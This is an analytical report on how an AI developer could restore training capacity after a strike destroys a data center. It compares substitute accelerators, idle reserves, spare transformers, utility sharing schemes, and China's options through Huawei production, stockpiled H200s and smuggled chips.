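Before resuming training, the team reruns a stretch it completed before the strike and compares the results. Small numerical differences are normal, but a growing gap points to a software error or a faulty machine. The team also tests at full scale, since some network faults appear only when every accelerator is communicating.

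The table gives rough planning figures for three cases.

| Step | Same accelerators, own site | Older model from the same family, rented | Different family, software not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the site and agree terms | 1 day | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Free the machines and copy the files | 1 to 2 days | 1 to 6 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Adapt the software | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 4 weeks | 2 to 6 months |
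| Test and resume | 2 to 4 days | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Restart time | 5 to 10 days | 3 to 11 weeks | 3 to 8 months |

The totals for rented machines assume that engineers adapt the software on a few accelerators while the operator frees the rest. In the last column, buying new accelerators of the original type might be just as quick if the project has a hall and power for them.

### Why some accelerators are unsuitable

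Accelerators pause to exchange results at every step of a training run, and slow links make these pauses longer. Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a trillion-parameter model and have to exchange 2 terabytes at every step. Over a link of 1 terabit per second, the exchange takes 16 seconds. If the calculations take 20 seconds, each step takes 36 seconds, and the run goes at slightly more than half speed. Engineers can recover some of the loss by sending data while the calculations continue. Servers that companies installed to answer users' requests often have slow links too, because each request needs only a few machines.

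The surviving accelerators may have too little memory for the work. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has about 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and its accelerators share data over very fast links. An older server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes. If part of a model filled one rack, it would need 21 of these servers, with much slower links between them.

In ordinary training, every accelerator waits for the slowest one at each step, so mixing generations wastes some of the faster ones' capacity. If half the accelerators are twice as fast as the rest and all get equal work, the fast ones sit idle half the time. Giving the fast ones twice as much work solves most of the problem, but the software has to support it. The problem applies to Colossus 1, which combines H100, H200 and GB200 accelerators, according to TechInformed.

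A project that has only ever used Nvidia's software can't quickly move to a different family of accelerators, such as Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, even if the machines are available. The H100-equivalent doesn't reflect this difficulty because it compares theoretical peak speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls the unit an imperfect proxy for real performance.

These limits are less severe for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, and separate groups of machines can do this with little communication. A project that loses its cluster during this stage could therefore use scattered servers that are nearly useless for the earlier stage.

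### Models that have used several sites or chip types

Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so its engineers have already done much of the work in the table's last column. But Anthropic may use each chip type for different models or stages, so it might not be able to move a half-finished training run between them in a few days.

Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported in 2025 that it had trained its 290-billion-parameter Ling-Plus model on several kinds of accelerator. Its engineers had to check calculations across the platforms, because small differences could grow during training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's accelerators, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

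Training across distant sites has also been done before. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model on TPUs in several data centers. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines from many providers on three continents, which exchanged results only once every hundred steps. However, Google had its own fast network, and Prime Intellect's model was tiny compared with frontier models.

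None of these companies seems to have published how long switching hardware took. The best evidence on speed is Anthropic's agreement in May 2026 to use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators. Anthropic expected access "within the month". SpaceX said in its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that capacity would ramp up during May and June. So a laboratory can take over a competitor's whole site within one or two months of signing a deal.

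The conditions were unusually good because SpaceX was moving its own training to Colossus 2 and Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*. Starting one large training run on all the machines would have required more testing. But neither company was responding to an emergency.

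### Four ways to get the capacity

| Source | Likely speed | Legal basis | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's other sites | Days | Its rights as owner or tenant | Its own researchers, then its customers |
| A commercial contract | Days for small amounts, 1 to 3 months for a whole site | Ordinary contract law | Customers who are outbid or whose contracts end |
| An agreement with another laboratory | Weeks if arranged in advance, otherwise months | Contract, within antitrust law | The other laboratory's researchers and customers |
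| Government direction | Weeks at best, with no close precedent | Probably the Defense Production Act | Whoever the government's order displaces |

A project should first move the work to its other sites, where it can pause its own experiments without anyone's permission. A laboratory that rents accelerators has to check its contracts. It may be free to change what it runs on the machines it has reserved, but it usually can't claim the cloud company's other accelerators just because a strike destroyed the ones it was using.

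A buyer with enough money can sign a contract quickly, but can't displace a customer who has a firm reservation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end the contract between SpaceX and Anthropic with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX lost Colossus 2, it could therefore recover Colossus 1 in three months, or sooner if Anthropic agreed. Anthropic would lose the capacity it rents at Colossus 2, and could then lose Colossus 1 as well.

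Accelerators that companies have bought but not yet installed are another possible source. At the end of 2025 they amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents, assuming, as Epoch AI does, a three-month lag between purchase and installation. Using them would displace no current user, but most still need a data hall or installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company, needed about three months to install new equipment in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year.

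Rival laboratories could agree in advance to lend each other computing capacity after an attack. They would have to settle the price, the notice period and how to protect each other's model files, and they would need antitrust advice. A laboratory might hesitate to help a competitor finish a better model, but it might agree if it feared being the next target. The agreement would work best between companies that use the same chips.

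The government could try to order a cloud company to serve the project first, because the priority system covers services as well as goods. Courts might have to decide how far such an order could override existing reservations. A President who seized the machines would have a weaker legal case, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills. The government's own computers would add little capacity. El Capitan, its fastest supercomputer when it opened in 2024, has about 44,000 accelerators, each roughly comparable to an H100.

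### Replacing 200,000 accelerators with 300,000 older ones

Suppose a strike destroys a cluster of 200,000 accelerators when the current run has 60 days left. The project obtains 300,000 older accelerators, each half as fast. Because of slower links and less memory, they work at 80% of the old cluster's efficiency. The share of lost capacity they provide is

$$s = \frac{300{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{200{,}000} = 0.6$$

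The remaining 60 days of training therefore take 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 days. If the project also needs 30 days to restart, the run ends 130 days after the strike instead of 60, a setback of 70 days.

Efficiency matters as much as the number of accelerators. If it fell to 50% because the accelerators were spread over several poorly connected sites, the work would take 160 days. The project might finish sooner with fewer accelerators at one site.

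It also makes sense to start before every machine is available. With 400,000 of the older accelerators at 80% efficiency, the work would take 75 days. If the last 100,000 arrived two weeks late, waiting for them would bring the total to 89 days. Starting with 300,000 and adding the rest when they arrived would take about 79 days.

The 25 months it might take to rebuild the cluster would hardly affect a single run with two months left, but would matter much more to a project that needs years of training. If the project regained 60% of its old capacity after one month and the rest after 25, it would be set back by 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 1 = 10.6 months.

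### What displaced users lose

The project in the example keeps 300,000 accelerators from other users for 130 days, or about 940 million accelerator-hours. Renting them at an assumed $2.50 per accelerator-hour would cost about $2.3 billion. A buyer might have to pay more, judging by the SpaceX contract, which costs $1.25 billion a month. That is at most $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, and the true figure is lower because the price also includes part of Colossus 2. At $5.70, the example would cost about $5.3 billion.

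The rent is a low estimate of the value of the work that stops, because many customers would have paid more than the market price to keep their machines. Rental prices would also rise for everyone else. By May 2026, accelerator rental prices had already risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributed mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

For ordinary users, the loss would probably look like Anthropic's shortage before the SpaceX deal. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that the company had imposed aggressive limits on use and moved towards charging by usage. When it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool for most paying customers and stopped lowering the limits at peak times for some customers. A project that took the same machines for training could bring those limits back.

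A larger fleet would lose a smaller share of its capacity. If the 300,000 older accelerators were H100s and OpenAI had taken them all from serving customers at the end of 2025, it would have lost about a third of the capacity serving its roughly one billion users. If its fleet quadruples in 2026, as Epoch AI thought plausible, and the even split continues, taking the same number would remove less than a tenth of that capacity. OpenAI could avoid any effect on users by pausing experiments instead, but its researchers would have to put off work on the next model.

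## Holding spare accelerators and power equipment

An owner with too few accelerators elsewhere could prepare for a strike by buying replacements and storing them somewhere safe. Spare transformers last for decades and cost little compared with the site they protect. The risk of attack would have to be much higher to justify spare accelerators, which cost billions of dollars and are out of date within a few years.

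*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) gives equipment lifetimes for Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. Its power equipment lasts 25 years and its cooling system 20. Its accelerators do heavy work for 5 to 6 years, then lighter work for several more. A stored transformer can even gain value. According to POWER, power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019.

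### How fast accelerators lose value

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life, which gives one estimate of how long accelerators last. Amazon assumed three years in 2017, and Alphabet and Microsoft assumed four. By 2024 all three assumed six years, according to theCUBE Research.

In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some servers from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* cite the pace of AI development as a reason. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* puts the resulting increase in depreciation at $1.4 billion for the year. Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years the same month and expected to save $2.9 billion. These estimates are management judgments that affect reported profits, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a spare goes out of date.

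In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry claimed that the largest cloud companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Chris Brightman that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, and Fortune (2025) quotes another estimate of one to two years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the equipment over four to six years because that is how long it stays in use.

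Accelerators seem to be durable. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, points out that most of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama training run were not caused by dead accelerators, since a restart clears many memory errors. The operators of Delta, another American cluster, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. These rates are imprecise because they are based on only six replacements, but they are far too low to support a lifespan of one to three years.

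The hardware loses resale value much faster than it fails. The second-hand prices below come from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), and the H100's original price is Epoch AI's estimate for 2023.

| Accelerator | Original price | Second-hand price, March 2026 | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2018) | $10,000 | $60 | 48% |
| A100 40GB (2020) | $12,000 | $1,900 | 27% |
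| H100 (bought in mid-2023) | $30,000 | $18,500 | 16% |

Accelerators seem to lose resale value faster as they age, although Cao and colleagues found few second-hand prices from the first three or four years. The H100 has also held its value because accelerators are scarce.

Rents show the effect of scarcity more clearly. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts fell to $1.70 in October 2025 before rising again, according to Zeoli. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that on 7 September 2026 the trading platform Ornn put the hourly rent at $3.28 for an H100, $4.56 for an H200 and $6.75 for a B200. These figures are rough, because rents differ depending on how they are measured. In mid-October one index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental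 Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after their launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Zeoli estimates that an A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. At those rates, an A100 is worth keeping switched on, but it brings in far less than the $4.10 an hour Amazon charged in 2020.

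Rents could fall again. In October Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, warned that they would go into "freefall" if supply exceeded demand, and Burry agreed. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* notes that prices show no sign of this yet.

Much of the dispute comes from people measuring different things. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what an accelerator cost, what it can earn for its owner, what a buyer would pay for it, and what the same computing power would cost today. The last, its replacement value, matters most for a reserve, because the owner could instead keep the money and buy new accelerators after a strike.

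If new accelerators give 40% more performance per dollar each year, the owner of a two-year-old spare has

$$\frac{1}{1.4^2} \approx 51\%$$

of the performance that the same money would buy now. Epoch AI estimates that the improvement has averaged 49% a year since 2023, which would lower the figure to 45%. But the gains come in bursts. Nvidia's claims for Vera Rubin, at $40 billion per gigawatt and twice the training per watt, imply only about 25% more training per dollar than Blackwell.

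Old spares are also less energy-efficient. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year. On that trend, a two-year-old spare does about half as much work per megawatt as a new accelerator, which would be a serious drawback for an owner relying on scarce power from temporary turbines.

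### What an idle reserve costs

Take a 500 MW site with $20 billion of Vera Rubin equipment, whose owner stores enough to replace a quarter of it. The reserve costs $5 billion. It contains about 44,000 accelerators in roughly 600 racks, so it would fit in a warehouse. The yearly cost is

$$C = \text{loss of value} + \text{cost of capital} + \text{storage}$$

At 40% improvement a year, the reserve loses 29% of its value in the first year. Adding assumed costs of 10% for capital and 1% for storage and insurance brings the total first-year cost to 40% of the reserve's value, or $2 billion.

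Now suppose that a strike destroys the accelerators but leaves the halls and power supply usable. New accelerators take nine months, while the spares are running after one. The owner has a quarter of its capacity for eight extra months, equivalent to two months of work by the whole site. If $p$ is the chance of such a strike in a given year, $m$ the months saved and $V$ the value of a month, the expected benefit is $p \times m \times V$. The reserve pays when $p$ is greater than

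$$p = \frac{C}{m \times V} = \frac{\$2\text{ billion}}{2V}$$

| Value of one month of the whole site's work | Chance of a strike per year at which the reserve pays |
|---|---|
| $0.2 billion | Never |
| $0.9 billion | Never |
| $5 billion | 20% |
| $20 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion | 1% |

The first row uses the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, scaled up to 500 MW. The second row is roughly what the site's accelerators would earn at the September rent for a B200. On either figure, the reserve would lose money even if a strike were certain every year. A reserve makes sense only for an owner, most likely a government, that values a month's delay at many times the rent.

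A larger reserve has the same break-even probability, because its cost and the months it saves grow in proportion. Sharing one reserve among several sites helps more. If ten sites each have an independent 1% chance of such a strike, the chance that at least one needs the reserve is nearly 10%. The benefit is smaller if an attacker hits several sites at once.

The result also depends on how fast the spares lose value. If they lose 16% a year, the H100's average, the reserve costs $1.35 billion in the first year, and the break-even probability in the $20 billion row falls from 5% to about 3%.

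But the calculation leaves out the income an idle accelerator could have earned. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year. An owner who had stored it for that year would have given up income equal to 81% of its price. Storage would have done very little to preserve its value, because accelerators lose value mainly as newer ones compete with them, whether or not they are running.

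### Cheaper ways to have accelerators ready

Since use does the accelerators so little harm, the owner can run the reserve at another site, on jobs it can stop at short notice. Suppose customers pay 30% less (an invented discount) for machines they may lose at any moment. At the B200 rent and 70% use, the 44,000 accelerators would earn about $1.8 billion a year at full price, so the discount would cost the owner about $0.5 billion a year, a quarter of the cost of leaving them idle. The reserve would also already have power and cooling at the other site, so the owner could use it even if the strike destroyed the main site's substation.

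An owner that prefers to store new accelerators could move the stored ones into ordinary service every six months and replace them with a new batch. The reserve would never be more than six months old, but it wouldn't be any cheaper. Each batch would lose about 15% of its value before it started work, or about 31% over a year, slightly more than the 29% in the original calculation.

The owner could also keep accelerators that are no longer used for frontier training. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that companies can move older chips to less demanding tasks. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that demand for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may further extend the useful lives of these chips. Ornn sells data on the rental market, so it benefits from interest in older chips. An owner could serve customers on old accelerators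 in normal times and move newer ones to training after a strike.

Very old accelerators are cheap enough to store, but they wouldn't help much. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that could run a 70-billion-parameter model for users. It would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, compared with $600,000 for a new system with eight B200s. On an average electricity grid, its carbon emissions per unit of text were over 40 times those of current hardware, largely because older chips use more energy. After a strike, the cluster could serve a few users but couldn't support frontier training.

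The owner could also buy an option on future production, a contract that lets it buy part of a manufacturer's output at short notice. If the owner paid 5% a year for an option on $5 billion of equipment, and the equipment arrived after three months instead of nine, the option would save 1.5 months of the whole site's work for $250 million a year. The break-even probability would be a sixth of the figure for an idle reserve. The 5% is invented, and Nvidia may not want to sell such an option while it can't meet its existing orders. A contract based on the forward prices for computing that Ornn publishes could help pay for rented machines in a crisis, but if it settled in cash it wouldn't guarantee that any were available.

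Some accelerators that companies have bought but not installed may be waiting for electricity or data center space, according to IBTimes UK. A company with such accelerators would be a good partner for the owner of a site that has lost its own but still has working power. No one seems to publish a count of these stored accelerators, so a planner would have to ask likely holders before a strike. Tom's Hardware reports that CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power in August and only 1.5 gigawatts online, but that gap doesn't show how many accelerators it had waiting.

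If power is scarcer than accelerators, a spare hall with power connected may be the better reserve. A 125 MW hall would cost about $1.4 billion to build at the construction costs that Song and colleagues list. Keeping it would cost around $230 million a year (5% for wear, 10% for capital and 2% for upkeep), roughly a ninth of the cost of the accelerators that would fill it. The 5% assumes the hall lasts 20 years. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft recently raised its estimate for data center buildings from 15 years to 25, but also cites a 2024 study that found an average of 11.3 years.

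The owner could fill the spare hall with older accelerators running interruptible work, then swap them for replacements after a strike. But it would have to build the hall for the newest racks. Tom's Hardware explains that halls designed for A100s typically supply about 20 kilowatts per rack, roughly a sixth of what Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks draw.

### Why spare transformers are a better investment

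At the European prices quoted earlier, spares for all the transformers that the Argonne laboratory's 500 MW layout needs at full load would cost about $50 million. If holding them costs 4% of that a year in lost value, 10% in capital and 2% in storage and testing, the owner would pay $8 million a year.

In the earlier worked example, getting the transformers at once would bring recovery forward by six months, after which switchgear would set the date. At the commercial value of $0.23 billion a month, the break-even probability is

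$$p = \frac{\$8\text{ million}}{6 \times \$230\text{ million}} \approx 0.6\%$$

The spare set therefore pays for itself even if the owner expects to need it only once in about 170 years, or a probability of about 0.6% a year. If the transformers cost three times as much, the break-even probability is still under 2% a year. The same owner couldn't justify keeping a reserve of idle accelerators, however likely they were to be needed.

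The benefit still depends on which other spares the owner has. The table uses the invented lead times from the same example, in which a strike destroys the whole site.

| Spares held | Item with the longest wait | Recovery time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Transformers | 25 |
| Accelerators only | Transformers | 25 |
| Transformers only | Switchgear | 19 |
| Transformers and switchgear | Generators | 17 |
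| Transformers, switchgear and generators | Building repairs | 15 |
| All of these and accelerators | Building repairs | 15 |

Stored accelerators don't shorten recovery in this example, because the building would not be ready for them even if the owner had all the electrical spares. (An owner willing to run without generators could reach 15 months without storing any.) Stored accelerators would help if the owner also had a spare hall. If that hall had already been tested, installing them would take about two months, compared with about eleven to obtain and install new ones.

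NEMA (2018), the trade association for American electrical manufacturers, warned that one disaster could destroy both a utility's transformers and its backups unless the utility stores the backups securely off site. The spare in the Argonne layout protects against an ordinary breakdown, but if it stands beside the other units, one strike could destroy them all.

A remote warehouse should have a road or rail route that can carry a transformer, and a second route in case a bridge is down. The owner has to keep the insulation dry and test each unit regularly, and should store the matching bushings, relay settings and drawings with it so that crews don't have to wait for them.

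### Sharing transformers with utilities

Few utilities can afford enough large spares for their own worst case, so the industry has set up several ways to share them.

| Scheme | How it works | Who it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | Members keep a required number of spares and have the right to buy from one another | Utilities that sign its contract |
| SpareConnect | Members use a confidential website to ask one another for transformers and parts | Owners and operators of transmission equipment |
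| Grid Assurance | A company buys spares, keeps them in warehouses and charges a subscription | Its subscribers, including several large utilities |

The Edison Electric Institute, the association of American investor-owned electric companies, set up STEP with several utilities in 2006 in response to the threat of terrorism. By March 2016 it had 56 member utilities, according to Canary Media's *For grid resiliency, Midwest utility joins others in sharing critical transmission equipment*. According to the institute's *Spare Equipment and Grid Resilience Programs*, members get regulatory approval when they join, so they need no further approval to use the spares in an emergency declared by the President. Two New York utilities, NYSEG and RG&E, had to petition their state regulator for permission to take part, in *Petition of New York State Electric & Gas Corporation*.

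SpareConnect helps members find equipment, including bushings and fans. But the Edison Electric Institute describes it as a way to discuss "possible sharing", so a member can't count on getting what it asks for. Electrical Marketing reports that Grid Assurance subscribers can draw on its stock after physical attacks, cyberattacks, earthquakes, solar storms and severe weather. Grid Assurance says the subscription also covers financing and storage costs.

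Congress once ordered the Department of Energy to study a strategic transformer reserve. Canary Media reported that the department advised against a federally owned reserve and recommended building on the industry's own schemes. Grid Assurance, which had an interest in the decision, welcomed this and claimed to be the only industry-led scheme that increased the number of spares ready for use. Under a sharing agreement, utilities can move existing spares to where they are needed most, but this can't make up for having too few. New transformers now take more than two years on average to obtain, so the case for a federal reserve seems stronger than it was then.

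A shared spare must match the site's voltage and impedance, and crews must be able to move it there. The Department of Energy's *Distribution Transformer Webinar Text Alternative* reports that distribution transformers, which are smaller, come in almost 40,000 configurations in the United States, and this variety makes them harder to share in emergencies. An owner that chose a design already common among nearby utilities would have a better chance of borrowing a unit.

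A data center's owner probably can't use STEP directly, since it isn't a utility. It might qualify for SpareConnect if it owns a high-voltage substation, and it could ask Grid Assurance for a subscription, though neither scheme seems to have published terms for data centers. The owner's best option may be to rely on its local utility, which could call on other STEP members' spares after a strike if it belongs to STEP and owns the substation. The utility might still restore power to homes and hospitals first.

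The owner could instead pay the utility to buy an extra transformer that fits both the campus and the utility's substations. The utility could use it for ordinary failures, and the contract would give the data center first claim on it after an attack. PJM's *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces*, guidance from the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, says that critical equipment with long lead times should have a spare and that new facilities should follow this principle. The contract should also specify who replaces the spare if the utility uses it, because otherwise the data center could be left without one.

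## China's capacity to replace a destroyed cluster

A Chinese owner who lost a cluster might wait longest for accelerators, while an American owner would probably wait longest for transformers and circuit breakers. China is the world's largest manufacturer of transformers, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. American export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia.

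### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It based this forecast on estimates of how much memory Huawei could get from each source. The last column below roughly converts Ascend chips to H100s, counting a 910C as 0.77 of an H100 and a 950 as half of one.

| Model | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
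|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory slower than HBM | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 40,000 |

Other estimates are lower. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, or roughly 460,000 H100-equivalents. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is 1 to 2% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia produces 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, Huawei would produce 230,000 to 460,000. Much of the disagreement may be about the 950PR. Without it, Epoch AI's total falls to about 500,000.

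Several smaller companies also make accelerators. Cambricon aims to produce 500,000 chips in 2026, but it competes with Huawei for factory capacity and needs HBM too, according to Tom's Hardware. If the new chips match the average performance of those Cambricon has already sold, they would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese production, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million.

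**Factory capacity and yields.** SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's processors. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's advanced lines would process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need at most 20,000. Wafer supply should therefore not be the main limit on Ascend production, even though SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does.

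The yield, or share of chips without a fatal defect, falls quickly as chips get larger:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

Here $D$ is the number of defects per square millimetre and $A$ is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimetre processors in the 910C and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre ones in the 950. This probably explains why Huawei made the newer processors smaller.

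Production is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Rack assembly, shipping and installation would add three more months, so a cluster built from scratch would take about 11 months even with no queue.

Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled HBM and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC.

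It isn't clear that Chinese memory makers are ready to supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet do so. CXMT was reportedly still doing early production runs of its HBM3E. If Huawei made no 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, its output would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents lower than Epoch AI estimates.

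Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. An owner who loses a cluster in 2027 could find it harder to replace than one who loses a cluster in 2026 or 2028, because the stockpile will be gone and domestic production will still be growing.

### Replacing 100,000 Ascend accelerators

Suppose a strike destroys a cluster of 100,000 Ascend 910Cs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 650,000 of these chips as about 499,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the cluster has about as much computing power as 77,000 H100s, or about 20,000 of the newer chips that Nvidia is selling in 2026. Nvidia produces that much computing power in about 30 hours.

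For China, the time needed to produce the replacements is

$$\text{weeks} = 52 \times \frac{77{,}000}{\text{annual output} \times \text{share the owner gets}}$$

| Estimate of Huawei's annual output | H100-equivalents | Weeks with all the output | Weeks with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: Epoch AI, all models | 880,000 | 5 | 18 |
| Epoch AI, without the 950PR | 500,000 | 8 | 32 |
| Low: Institute for Progress, 1% of Nvidia's output | 230,000 | 17 | 70 |
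| Only chips with Chinese HBM, at the 2026 rate | 120,000 | 33 | 133 |

With a quarter of Huawei's output, the owner would wait four months on the high estimate of that output and 16 months on the low one. The high estimate is too generous for a training cluster because Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering users' requests, where slow memory matters less. The last row shows the risk of losing foreign HBM before Chinese production grows.

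The owner may not be able to get more 910Cs once the stockpiled memory runs out. The 950DT is newer but has only about half an H100's peak speed, so the owner would need roughly 150,000 of them to replace 100,000 910Cs. That is nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production in 2026. ServerNews's *Глава Huawei* reports that the next model, the 960DT, is planned for early 2027. Huawei expects that generation to be twice as fast, which would reduce the number needed to about 77,000.

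Peak speed overstates what Ascend chips do in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. This hardly affects the comparison between old and new Ascends, but it means fewer than 77,000 H100s might do the same work as the destroyed cluster.

Replacing a larger cluster, such as one with the computing power of Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents), would take Huawei's entire output for 15 months on Epoch AI's estimate, and for nearly five years on the low estimate.

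### The Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong

China could replace the smaller cluster much faster with Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The 77,000 needed to match the destroyed cluster would be 13% of that stock.

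The stockpile exists because American and Chinese policy have diverged. The Trump administration agreed in 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers, and requires buyers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

China then held back the imports because it wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In July a US official testified that shipments had been "minimal". This fits ServerNews's report that H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the quarter to July.

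Sales then grew, and in the quarter to October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper equipment, the generation that includes the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. At roughly $27,000 per chip, Nvidia's reported sales since the spring would account for only about 120,000 chips. If the count of 600,000 is right, Nvidia or its distributors probably still own many of the chips in Hong Kong.

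Ownership of the chips matters because Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Beijing could approve imports within days after a strike, but it would need the chips' owners to release them. If they did, the cluster's owner could plausibly be training on H200s within two to four months. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on China's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. At that price, 77,000 H200s would cost almost $9 billion.

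The owner can't count on the policy staying as it is. President Trump has suggested that the United States might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*), and the foreign ministry stood by its criticism of them on 23 November (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). If the United States carried out the strike, it would presumably try to stop every sale.

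### Smuggled chips and rented computing

ChinaTalk estimates how much computing power China has from each source. Its figures mostly cover chips acquired by the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
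| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. In a speech that a reader pointed out, the Chinese government put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit calculations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million total for the three sources inside China in ChinaTalk's table.

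**Smuggling.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes smugglers brought in more of the newest chips. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

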